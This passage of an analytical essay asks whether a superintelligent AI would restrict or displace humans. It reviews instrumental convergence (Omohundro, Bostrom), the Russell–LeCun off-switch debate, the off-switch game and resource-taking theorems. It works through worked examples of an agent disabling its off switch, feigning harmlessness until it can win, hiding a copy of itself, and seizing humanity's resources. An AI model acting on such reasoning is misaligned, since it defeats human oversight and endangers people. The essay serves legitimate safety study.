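| Empathic concern | −0.46 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.17 |
| Level of education | −0.02 |

The researchers were testing many correlations at once, so they set a stricter standard, which the result for open-minded thinking didn't meet. The study didn't measure intelligence, and education is only a rough substitute. But people's attitudes to animals were much more closely related to their empathy and their views about hierarchy than to their level of education.

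How carefully people think may be what matters. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, ran experiments with 3,288 people in total, encouraging some to rely on reason and others on emotion. In one experiment, participants said how they would divide $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals. Those told to rely on reason gave the human charity about $73 on average, compared with $55 for those told to rely on emotion. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, though, the reason group divided the money more evenly, giving the dogs $63, compared with $74 in the emotion group.

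Participants in that experiment liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans mattered more morally. Deliberation seems to have made them act on their moral views instead of their affections. If so, more thinking helps the weaker party only when the thinker's principles already favour it.

Comparing children with adults provides another test, since adults can reason better. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) told children aged 6 to 10 and adults a story in which magical snow had made some humans and some monkeys very smart and others much less so. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save. In both the United States (122 participants) and Spain (185), children favoured humans less than adults did. American adults also preferred to save a smart individual over a less smart one of the same species, while American children showed no significant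 preference.

Adults differ from children in many ways besides intelligence, including years of living in a society that eats meat. But growing up doesn't make people value animals more. The adults' preference for smarter beings is also discouraging, because a superintelligence that shared it would rank humans below itself.

These differences between people are modest, and humanity as a whole still slaughters more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Industrial farms raise a large share of these animals in crowded sheds. The most intelligent species on Earth has not become gentle towards animals in general, though it has produced vegetarians and laws against cruelty.

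Very little of the harm people do to chickens comes from a wish to dominate them. Caviola, Everett and Faber note that most people eat meat even though they don't want to hurt animals. Shoppers want a cheap dinner, and farmers want to make a living.

### One family of minds

None of this evidence includes a mind that people built. Biologists who compare species have to correct for kinship, because related species may share a trait simply by inheriting it from a common ancestor. The comparison of female primates included an analysis with this correction. No such correction can extend the results to AI, because every animal in the sample evolved by natural selection.

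Comparisons between people cover an even narrower range of drives. Someone with an IQ of 130 has much the same drives as someone with an IQ of 100, because both inherited them from the same ancestors. A study could find that intelligence makes people kinder because it helps them act on empathy they already have, but that finding would not be evidence about a machine without empathy.

### Breeding and natural selection

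Some researchers argue that AI does evolve. Natural selection can work on anything that varies, competes and passes on its traits, including computer programs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He thinks selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, and he expects the same of AI.

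*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that puts people out of work is selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. So Hendrycks could be right about which systems will spread even if none of them wants power. But natural selection gave animals drives that helped them survive and reproduce, and long competition might give machines drives too.

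The opposing view is that developers breed AI much as farmers breed animals. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that animals are domestic when humans control their reproduction. Dogs have evolved for thousands of years, but most breeds are friendly because people didn't let aggressive dogs breed. People similarly decide which AI models to develop and release, so GPT-4 didn't have to defeat other models in the wild for GPT-5 to follow it. Customers mostly want AI that is helpful and safe, so companies have a reason to remove dangerous behaviour.

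Domestication has limits, as the same essay acknowledges. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still fight to stay alive. AI doesn't start with a wolf's drives, which may make it easier to domesticate, but developers may still have to train out drives that a language model picked up from people.

Breeders also get only the traits they select for. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army might want an aggressive AI. The essay quotes Darwin as saying that humans can select only for "external and visible characters". This limit is a serious problem for the analogy, because a developer who discards every model that shows a wish for power might keep one that hides it. Unlike a dog, a superintelligence might be able to plan to deceive its breeder over several generations.

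The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses *The selfish machine?*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Simon Friederich and a co-author, who argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, so even ruthless competition between companies needn't favour selfish AI. But they accept that superintelligent AIs would be gravely dangerous if they went feral, meaning reproduced and competed without human supervision.

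In a paper that Quillette describes, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish AI that humans breed from AI that evolves in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether humans will keep control of AI's reproduction. An agent that escapes from a sandbox becomes feral in this sense only if it also copies itself and leaves descendants that no human selected.

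## Why would an agent with no wish to dominate restrict humans?

A machine with no interest in power could still have a practical reason to restrict people, because they might stop it from doing what it does care about. In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

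*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) considers a robot that values only winning at chess. The robot can't win any games without power, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, which roboticists often assure nervous onlookers they can always do. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. The robot doesn't hate him or fear death, and it would have the same reason to stop a tree from falling on the power line.

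### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He later sorted them into four groups. A machine will protect itself, for example by storing copies of its data in several places. It will acquire resources, which for the chess robot might mean computing power and money for tutors. It will also look for ways to use its resources more efficiently, and improve its own design. Self-protection includes protecting its goal. The robot would resist being made to care about draughts as well, because that change would lead it to play less chess.

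Omohundro expects these drives in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. He thinks a machine that can rewrite itself will remove the inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, paying for every ticket, and end up no better off. An agent without such flaws acts as an expected-utility maximiser, meaning it scores the possible outcomes of each action, weights those scores by probability and picks the action with the highest total. Competition removes only the flaws that rivals currently exploit, but a machine that inspects its own design could look for all of them.

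Bostrom doubts that an agent would always make its beliefs consistent. An agent that never bets loses little by holding beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit, and it saves the effort of fixing them. But a chess robot doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences to work out that it can't play without power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, though adults in his audiences stood up red-faced to object.

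One objection, from Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space in which its programmers defined it. This is true of a program like Deep Blue, which searched through chess positions. None of those positions included a person about to unplug the computer, and a faster computer would only have examined more positions. Omohundro is talking about machines that choose actions in the world and predict the results. If such a machine's goal is to win chess games, being unplugged matters because it affects how many games the machine wins.

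### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom shares Omohundro's basic idea but avoids the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. People who file a tax return to avoid a fine don't usually feel a drive to file it. Similarly, a superintelligence could try to survive or to control people without feeling any urge to, if it worked out that doing so would help it achieve its goals.

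Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is more cautious than Omohundro's claim about AI of any design. Bostrom claims only that many agents are likely to share certain instrumental goals, because those goals help in a wide range of situations. He discusses five such goals and gives exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working on its final goal | A copy with the same goal can do the work |
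| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work on those instead | Others would make better deals with it if it had a different goal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It can rely on expert advice |
| Improving technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Development costs more than it saves |
| Acquiring resources | Almost any project can use more matter and energy | Rivals have already taken everything in reach |

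Even intelligence is sometimes not worth keeping. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Humans could interfere with all five goals, but they threaten the first two most directly because they could switch the agent off or change what it wants. Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental for a software agent than survival. An agent with a thousand copies could spare one of them, but it would lose nearly everything, by its own standards, if someone retrained them all to want something else. He concludes that even an agent that only calculates digits of pi would often have a reason to eliminate potential threats. He notes that humans might be among those threats and are also a source of raw materials.

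### The coffee robot

In a 2016 article for Scientific American, Stuart Russell made the argument with a simpler machine, a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. He wrote that it would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He defended this claim in a 2019 Facebook discussion of LeCun and Zador's essay, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

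Russell described a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In his example, the agent is a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot had no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

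LeCun's main answer was that nobody would build such a robot. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards, and "rather incompetent" not to have a way of adding more safeguards when it misbehaved. He compared this to a car without brakes, which would kill people but which nobody would have a reason to build. If the safeguards failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine just to neutralise it. LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee.

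The last point is true of some robots, but perhaps not of an expected-utility maximiser. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. It would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do, and a coffee robot with the same design might keep guarding the cup.

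In reply to the point about safeguards, Russell said that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, because the company had corrected the bad side effects that appeared, much as governments change laws that turn out to have loopholes.

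But LeCun's proposal works only if the machine accepts correction. Facebook's ranking software couldn't anticipate that engineers would change its objective, let alone stop them. An agent that could do both would have an instrumental reason to resist, as the coffee robot would, because a new objective would interfere with its present one.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, thought the main question was whether people could give machines the right values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and that Russell wouldn't. Bengio hoped that machines could learn human values, but he worried about relying on people to correct their mistakes. More powerful agents can more easily exploit the gap between their stated objective and what people wanted, and each mistake does more damage, so people have less time to react.

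LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. That may be true of animals, which have to feel hungry or afraid before they do much. But Bostrom's complaint about the word "drive" applies here. The coffee robot compares whole plans and picks the highest-scoring one, so an instrumental goal can still determine what it does.

### Hinton's version

In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, restated the argument. Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI, he said, would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

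An AI's understanding of what people meant would protect them only if the AI also cared about it. Hinton said that the main concern of present AI systems is achieving whatever goal someone gives them, not our well-being. He added that an AI much smarter than us would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". People could interfere with its goal just by being slow or making mistakes, even if nobody was trying to switch it off.

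### The coffee robot in numbers

The robot's reason to restrict someone depends on its circumstances. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman in the house will stop the robot with probability 0.02, so it delivers the coffee with probability 0.98 if it leaves her alone. It could first lock her in another room so that she can't stop it, but the time and battery power this takes would lower its chance of success by 0.005, leaving it at 0.995. A robot that cares only about coffee will lock her in to gain the extra 0.015.

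Zador objected to Russell's example, arguing that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build "protector robots". Suppose the robot's attempt to lock a person up has a 5% chance of failing or provoking resistance, in which case it never delivers the coffee. Its chance of delivering the coffee is then 0.95 × 0.995, or about 94.5%, compared with about 98% if it leaves her alone, so it does better to leave her alone. It would try to lock her up only if the risk of failure were below about 1.5%.

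Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem, and that pressing the button was still the best plan in the original model. He was right about the model, which is enough to show that an agent can have a reason to disable people without wishing to dominate them. But we can't tell from the model how often real circumstances would resemble it, and the risk of retaliation is a good reason to think they often wouldn't.

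If the robot becomes far more capable, restricting the woman gets easier, but she also becomes less able to interfere. If the robot's loss from restricting her falls to 0.0005 and her chance of stopping it falls to 0.0001, the robot no longer has a reason to control her, even if the attempt is certain to work.

| Situation | Chance of success if it leaves her alone | Chance of success if it restricts her |
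|---|---|---|
| The attempt always works | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| The attempt fails 5% of the time | 0.98 | 0.945 |
| The robot is far more capable | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |

The result depends on whether the cost or the threat falls by a larger factor. In this example, the cost fell by a factor of 10 and the threat by a factor of 200. If the threat had also fallen by a factor of 10, to 0.002, the robot would still have locked the door.

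People's treatment of bees fits the last row of the table. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* observes that although bees can be a nuisance and sometimes a serious threat, people have no incentive to eradicate them, even though they could.

A capable agent would also look for the easiest way to protect its goal, which might involve little interference with people. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, who hopes to avoid machines that nobody can switch off. The force field would still limit what humans could do, but much more narrowly than imprisoning or killing them would.

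### Before the agent is secure

A superintelligence would be safe from humans if it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no one else could stop it. A new superintelligence might not start with that lead. Until it gained one, people might be able to switch it off or change its goals, so it could have the strongest reason to restrict them when trying would be dangerous for it.

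Such an agent might try to appear harmless. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximiser would try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and would show no sign of conflict until it was nearly certain to win. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed in his reply. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly treats a takeover attempt as rational only if the AI can plan, has goals of the right kind and has a realistic chance of success.

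The second row of the table describes a robot in this position. It leaves the woman alone, so she can't tell it apart from a robot that has no reason to restrict her. But it has a reason to reduce its risk of failure from 5% to below 1.5%, perhaps by putting a copy of itself on a computer she doesn't know about. Bostrom warns that an agent cooperating for instrumental reasons will stop as soon as it expects to do better without us.

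### Humans could build a rival

People who have built one superintelligence could probably build another. The second might have a different use for the same matter and energy, and be strong enough to take them. Humans could therefore remain a threat to the first long after they had lost any chance of switching it off.

Suppose the far more capable robot faces a 1% chance that people will build a rival that stops it. If it leaves them alone, its chance of success is now only about 0.99. Restricting them is again the better plan if it prevents the rival and the effort lowers the robot's chance of success by only 0.0005. Supervising every laboratory on Earth might lower that chance by more, but it would be worth doing for any reduction up to about 0.01.

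An agent with this motive wouldn't need to control everything people do. It could shut down chip factories and AI laboratories but leave farming and sport alone. Its reasons would be different if it suspected that other superintelligences already existed, whether on Earth or elsewhere in the universe. Bostrom says we don't fully understand how this would affect an agent's plans.

The size of the agent's goal also matters. Fetching coffee takes a few minutes, so even a short delay is noticeable. An agent that plans to calculate digits of pi for a million years could spend a whole year securing itself against humans and lose only a millionth of its working time. That would be worthwhile even if the chance of human interference over the whole period were 0.0001. Bostrom similarly argues that extra security might come to take so few resources that a superintelligence would keep adding to its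 defences indefinitely, even though each addition helped less than the last. So the conclusion that a very capable agent would stop bothering with humans is more convincing for agents with small tasks than for those with enormous ones.

### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would let people switch it off. In the Facebook discussion, Russell, a co-author, recommended the paper's approach of building a machine to be unsure what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective.

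The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but she can't state exactly what she values, so it has to guess. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. The robot can bypass her and act, which gives her U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

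Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the woman knows what is good for her, she will allow the action when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone, because it learns from her decision whether the action is good.

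Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the human is rational. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good still gains by waiting, though only by 0.1 in this example.

But people make mistakes. If the woman makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* to the robot that is 60% sure, so it will defer to her as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. The robot that is 99% sure will defer only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time, and a completely certain robot will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

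For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, the paper gives a formula for the gain from waiting, Δ:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and the variance σ² measures its uncertainty about U. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value to her rises. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. An unsure robot gains by waiting if the human is discerning, but a confident robot loses by waiting if she often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and the earlier paper's model of human error as typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that this choice depends on only five statistics.

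A superintelligence might have reason to defer less often than the robot in the game does. It could be right far more often than we are about what will benefit us, and our decisions might then be as little use to it as the toddler's are to the car. This could give even Hinton's "very benevolent" AI a reason to take control. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only by watching whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide what to do. A superintelligence could learn a great deal about human wishes by reading.

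Designers can't make a robot both useful and easy to correct just by keeping it as unsure as possible about what people want. If it has no idea, it can't choose a sensible action to propose, and the loss in usefulness grows as it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells robots might therefore prefer a confident one that is more useful but harder to correct.

An AI may also resist being switched off because it knows something the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each observe only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new incentives to disable its off switch. For example, a robot might detect a gas leak that its owner can't smell. If it expects her to switch it off when it starts breaking a window to let the gas out, and it has no time to explain, it may serve her better by disabling the switch first.

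In both versions of the game, the robot has a reason to defer because its goal is to serve the human. A paperclip maximiser might also be unsure of its goal, perhaps because it doesn't know whether staples count. But unless that goal depends on what people want, it learns nothing about staples from seeing a woman reach for the plug, and it has the same reason to stop her as the chess robot had to stop the roboticist.

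## Would an agent that humans cannot threaten leave them alone?

A superintelligence might become so secure that nobody could switch it off, change its goals or build a rival to it. It would then have no defensive reason to restrict people. Many writers expect it to ignore us as we ignore ants, or to leave Earth because space holds far more resources.

### Ants and empty space

Singularity Weblog's *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* asks readers when they last had a gunfight with a colony of ants or helped ants build a better mound. World of Weird Things' *when machines won't need us anymore* (2025) imagines a machine that finds people mildly annoying at worst, ignores them, and withdraws into a virtual universe it has created.

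In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) predicts that AIs will "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as almost all of us left the East African Rift Valley. He reasons that people can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, thinks that humans and AIs already compete for land, but that AIs will find better energy in space and may then leave most of Earth to us.

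The ant comparison is plausible about motives, since hardly anyone hates ants. But ants do well around us largely because they can live in spaces we don't use and their nests contain little we want. People need farmland, fresh water and mild temperatures, and a superintelligence might have other uses for the land and energy that provide these.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to chimpanzees in "Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?", from *If Anyone Builds It*. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people care about them and almost nobody wants to exterminate them. People want wood and land, and chimpanzees live in the forest. People could clear more land without giving up the land they already had, so they kept clearing it.

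Tipler's own example works the same way. Some people left Africa and settled the other continents, but others stayed, and more than a billion people live there today. An AI could likewise expand into space without giving up Earth. Even a virtual universe has to run on physical computers, which take up room and use electricity.

### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model that bears directly on Tipler's claim. The model divides the universe into regions, one of which contains the humans. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. What it can do there depends on the resources it assigns to the region, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Resources include energy, matter, machines, and techniques for turning one resource into another.

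The agent scores the state of each region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent then follows the plan with the highest total score at the end. If the human region gets the same score whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to it. It may still act in the region, but only to collect resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a way of getting resources that eventually returns at least as much as it uses. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later generate at least that much. The formal definition is stricter, because every step has to return at least what went into it. Solar panels therefore qualify only if a step is long enough for them to generate the energy used to make them.

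By Theorem 2, an agent indifferent to the human region will take resources from it in all of its best plans if the region offers a "cheap lunch" and those resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them.

In the proof, let *u* be the highest score the agent can reach in the other regions without anything from the human region, and let *c* be the fixed score it assigns to the human region. A plan that leaves the humans alone scores at most *u* + *c*. If the agent takes the humans' resources and uses them well, it scores more than *u* elsewhere and still gets *c*, so leaving the humans alone can't be the best plan.

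Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares a bit about the human region. Let Δ be the difference between the scores it gives to that region's best and worst states, which is the most it could lose there. If the resources would raise its score elsewhere by more than Δ, all its best plans still involve taking them.

These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, which could be as little as one fallen branch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked through a simpler example, the Bit Universe, to find out how much an agent would take.

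### Burning bits

Each region of the Bit Universe is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may value them more in some regions than in others.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent indifferent only to the human region will burn all of that region's bits, or all but one. This holds as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as the human region has bits.

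The following illustration doesn't come from the paper. Region A holds four bits set to 0, and the agent gains 1 for each of them that it sets to 1. Humans live in region H, which holds four bits set to 1 that the agent doesn't value. If the agent leaves H alone, it has to get its energy from A, so it scores at most 2, by burning two of A's bits for the energy to change the other two. If it burns H's four bits instead, it can change all four bits in A and score 4.

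Now suppose the agent gives each intact bit in H a value of *w*. Leaving H alone scores 2 + 4*w*, and burning it still scores 4, so the agent spares H only if *w* is more than one half. (Burning part of H never beats both.) Theorem 3 gives the same limit, because burning H raises the score elsewhere by 2 and the agent can lose at most 4*w* in H.

The next version of the example adds region C, which has four bits the agent doesn't care about. Burning C provides enough resources for every change in A, so the agent can score 4 + 4*w* without touching H. Any *w* above zero is now enough to save H. If *w* is exactly zero, the agent's goal gives it no reason to burn C rather than H, so it may still burn H.

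This result supports Tipler less than it seems to. Region C, which stands for empty space, makes a difference only because the agent runs out of bits to change in A. Suppose A holds eight bits instead of four. The agent can burn C and two of A's own bits to change the other six, or burn C and H to change all eight. It again spares H only if *w* is more than one half.

| Bits to change in A | Spare region C? | Best score if the agent leaves H alone | Score if it burns all of H | It spares H when |
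|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 2 + 4*w* | 4 | *w* is above ½ |
| 4 | Yes | 4 + 4*w* | 4 | *w* is above 0 |
| 8 | Yes | 6 + 4*w* | 8 | *w* is above ½ |

Space has far more resources than Earth, but an agent could make paperclips from all of them. This abundance protects the humans in H only if the agent can fully achieve its goal with the resources outside H.

### What Earth is worth

Taking Earth's resources also has to be worth the effort, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it would be. In the figures they cite, a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living things on it hold another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average. That stored energy equals about ten days of sunlight, or roughly the energy in three litres of petrol.

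They add that the much greater supply of energy elsewhere wouldn't be enough to protect the biosphere. Solar panels may work better in the asteroid belt, and computers may be easier to cool in space, but an agent could build there and still strip the biosphere, unless stripping it took more resources than it yielded. Soares's test in *But why would the AI kill us?* is whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract it.

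The answer may depend on how far the agent has already expanded. Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so by these figures everything living on it holds roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second. An agent that had already surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would gain almost nothing by burning forests. But a new superintelligence would probably start on Earth with relatively few machines, and using nearby land, metal and fuel would be the quickest way to make more. Bardi may be right that competition for land would be temporary, but people might not survive until it ended.

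A superintelligence that collected the Sun's energy could also kill everyone without touching Earth, because the planet would freeze in the dark. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a series of posts by Yudkowsky republished by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave a gap in its collectors for Earth. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky argues that a need for such a small share is not enough reason for a superintelligence to give it up. He compares it to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same share of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't give to everyone who wants it.

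Yudkowsky's comparison supports the narrow point that wealth alone doesn't make an agent spend anything on a goal it doesn't have. He accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. Keeping the present population's bodies running would take even less energy than the sunlight that falls on Earth provides, since eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts.

Other estimates of what an AI would lose by sparing people are just as small. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Someone replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between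 a billionth and a trillionth more resources.

If the gain is tiny, a tiny Δ in Theorem 3 could be enough to save us, so a great deal depends on whether an AI would care about people even slightly. If it didn't care at all, even a gain of a trillionth would outweigh its concern for us.

### Displacement

An agent that burns the bits in region H displaces the people there rather than controlling them. Displacement means taking the land, energy or matter that people depend on, with what happens to them as a side effect. The agent would burn the same bits if the region were empty, and it has no interest in what the people there do. Similarly, a developer who drains a marsh to build houses displaces the frogs without penning them in or caring where they go.

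Displacement can limit what people can do more severely than a tyrant would, but an agent that displaces people would behave differently from one that wants to control them. An agent that valued control for its own sake would follow people who moved away and would have to keep some of them alive, whereas one that wanted their land would lose interest in them once they left, whether or not they had anywhere to go or anything to eat.

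*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how displacement could kill nearly everyone without anybody intending it. In their scenario, robots take over almost all paid work and become the main customers as well as the main producers. In more and more places, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that poisons people does not harm the machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve within a few years after farming ends.

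This scenario involves an economy of machines, many with legal rights, rather than a single superintelligence. It also involves some force, because some people rebel and the machines kill them "as pests".

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues that humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of rapid industrialisation unless they lose all their power almost at once. He expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction.

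Levin's objection shows how displacement could turn into control. People who couldn't threaten a superintelligence's survival might still cut its cables and smash its solar panels. If it lost more resources to this damage than guards and fences would require, it would have a reason to use them. But it would have a reason to control only the people who got in the way, and driving everyone out of the area, or killing them, might take fewer resources.

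It could also want people for their labour. The theorems don't specify how an agent will get resources from the human region. If forced labour were the most productive way, an indifferent agent would use it, and that would require a great deal of control. Soares doubts that we would stay useful for long, because a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange the same atoms into something better. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

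### Separate regions and rivals

One commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a guide to the paper, objected to calling the paper's result a proof of instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that a toy model can't prove anything about the real world until someone shows that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but expected other toy models to give similar results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also treats the model's specific rules about regions and resources as a limit on how well it supports a general claim.

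The division into separate regions is one of the less realistic rules, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that physics has no such boundaries. The example of the Sun suggests that people would often be worse off without these boundaries, since an agent could ruin Earth by acting somewhere else. But connections between regions could also protect people for a while. An agent whose computers depended on power stations run by humans would damage itself by starving the operators, at least until it had robots to replace them.

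The model also assumes that the agent can act everywhere at once, so using machines on Earth never leaves fewer for an asteroid. In reality, resources take time and equipment to collect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that whether more resources would help an AI depends on the system and its constraints. A superintelligence with few machines might do better to send them all to a richer site. This is a good reason to expect it to leave some places alone, such as a remote island with few resources, but a weaker reason to expect it to spare fertile plains near its first factories.

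Benson-Tilsen and Soares model other powerful agents only as part of an environment whose responses the agent can already predict. Real rivals could make displacement more likely. Greenblatt suggests that if several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that spared people might lose a substantial share of the resources to the others. But a rival that cared about people might defend them. The argument for displacement doesn't assume that the agent has no rivals, but whether people are displaced could depend on who the rivals are.

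### Does the agent have to be a maximiser?

The agent in the model always chooses the plan with the highest score, however small the advantage. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to sacrifice everything else for it. David Thorstad, its author, would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Heylighen similarly objects to picturing an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal that determines everything else, because biological intelligence isn't organised like that.

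An agent with several goals can still be a maximiser, though, and the model allows for this. Additional goals don't necessarily restrain it, since a paperclip maximiser that also wanted staples would have two reasons to strip the biosphere. In the model, Thorstad's scruples would appear as a large Δ, the amount he would lose by harming others. They are a reason to doubt that an AI would be indifferent to people, but they don't show that an indifferent AI would hold back, because it would have no such scruples.

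A more serious difficulty is that no real agent can compare every possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems may have little bearing on which plans a limited agent would find, but they argue that a sufficiently powerful agent that roughly maximises its score would probably take the resources if it could work out how. That seems right when the gain is large, but it is less convincing when the gain is a trillionth, which an approximate maximiser might never notice or think worth the planning.

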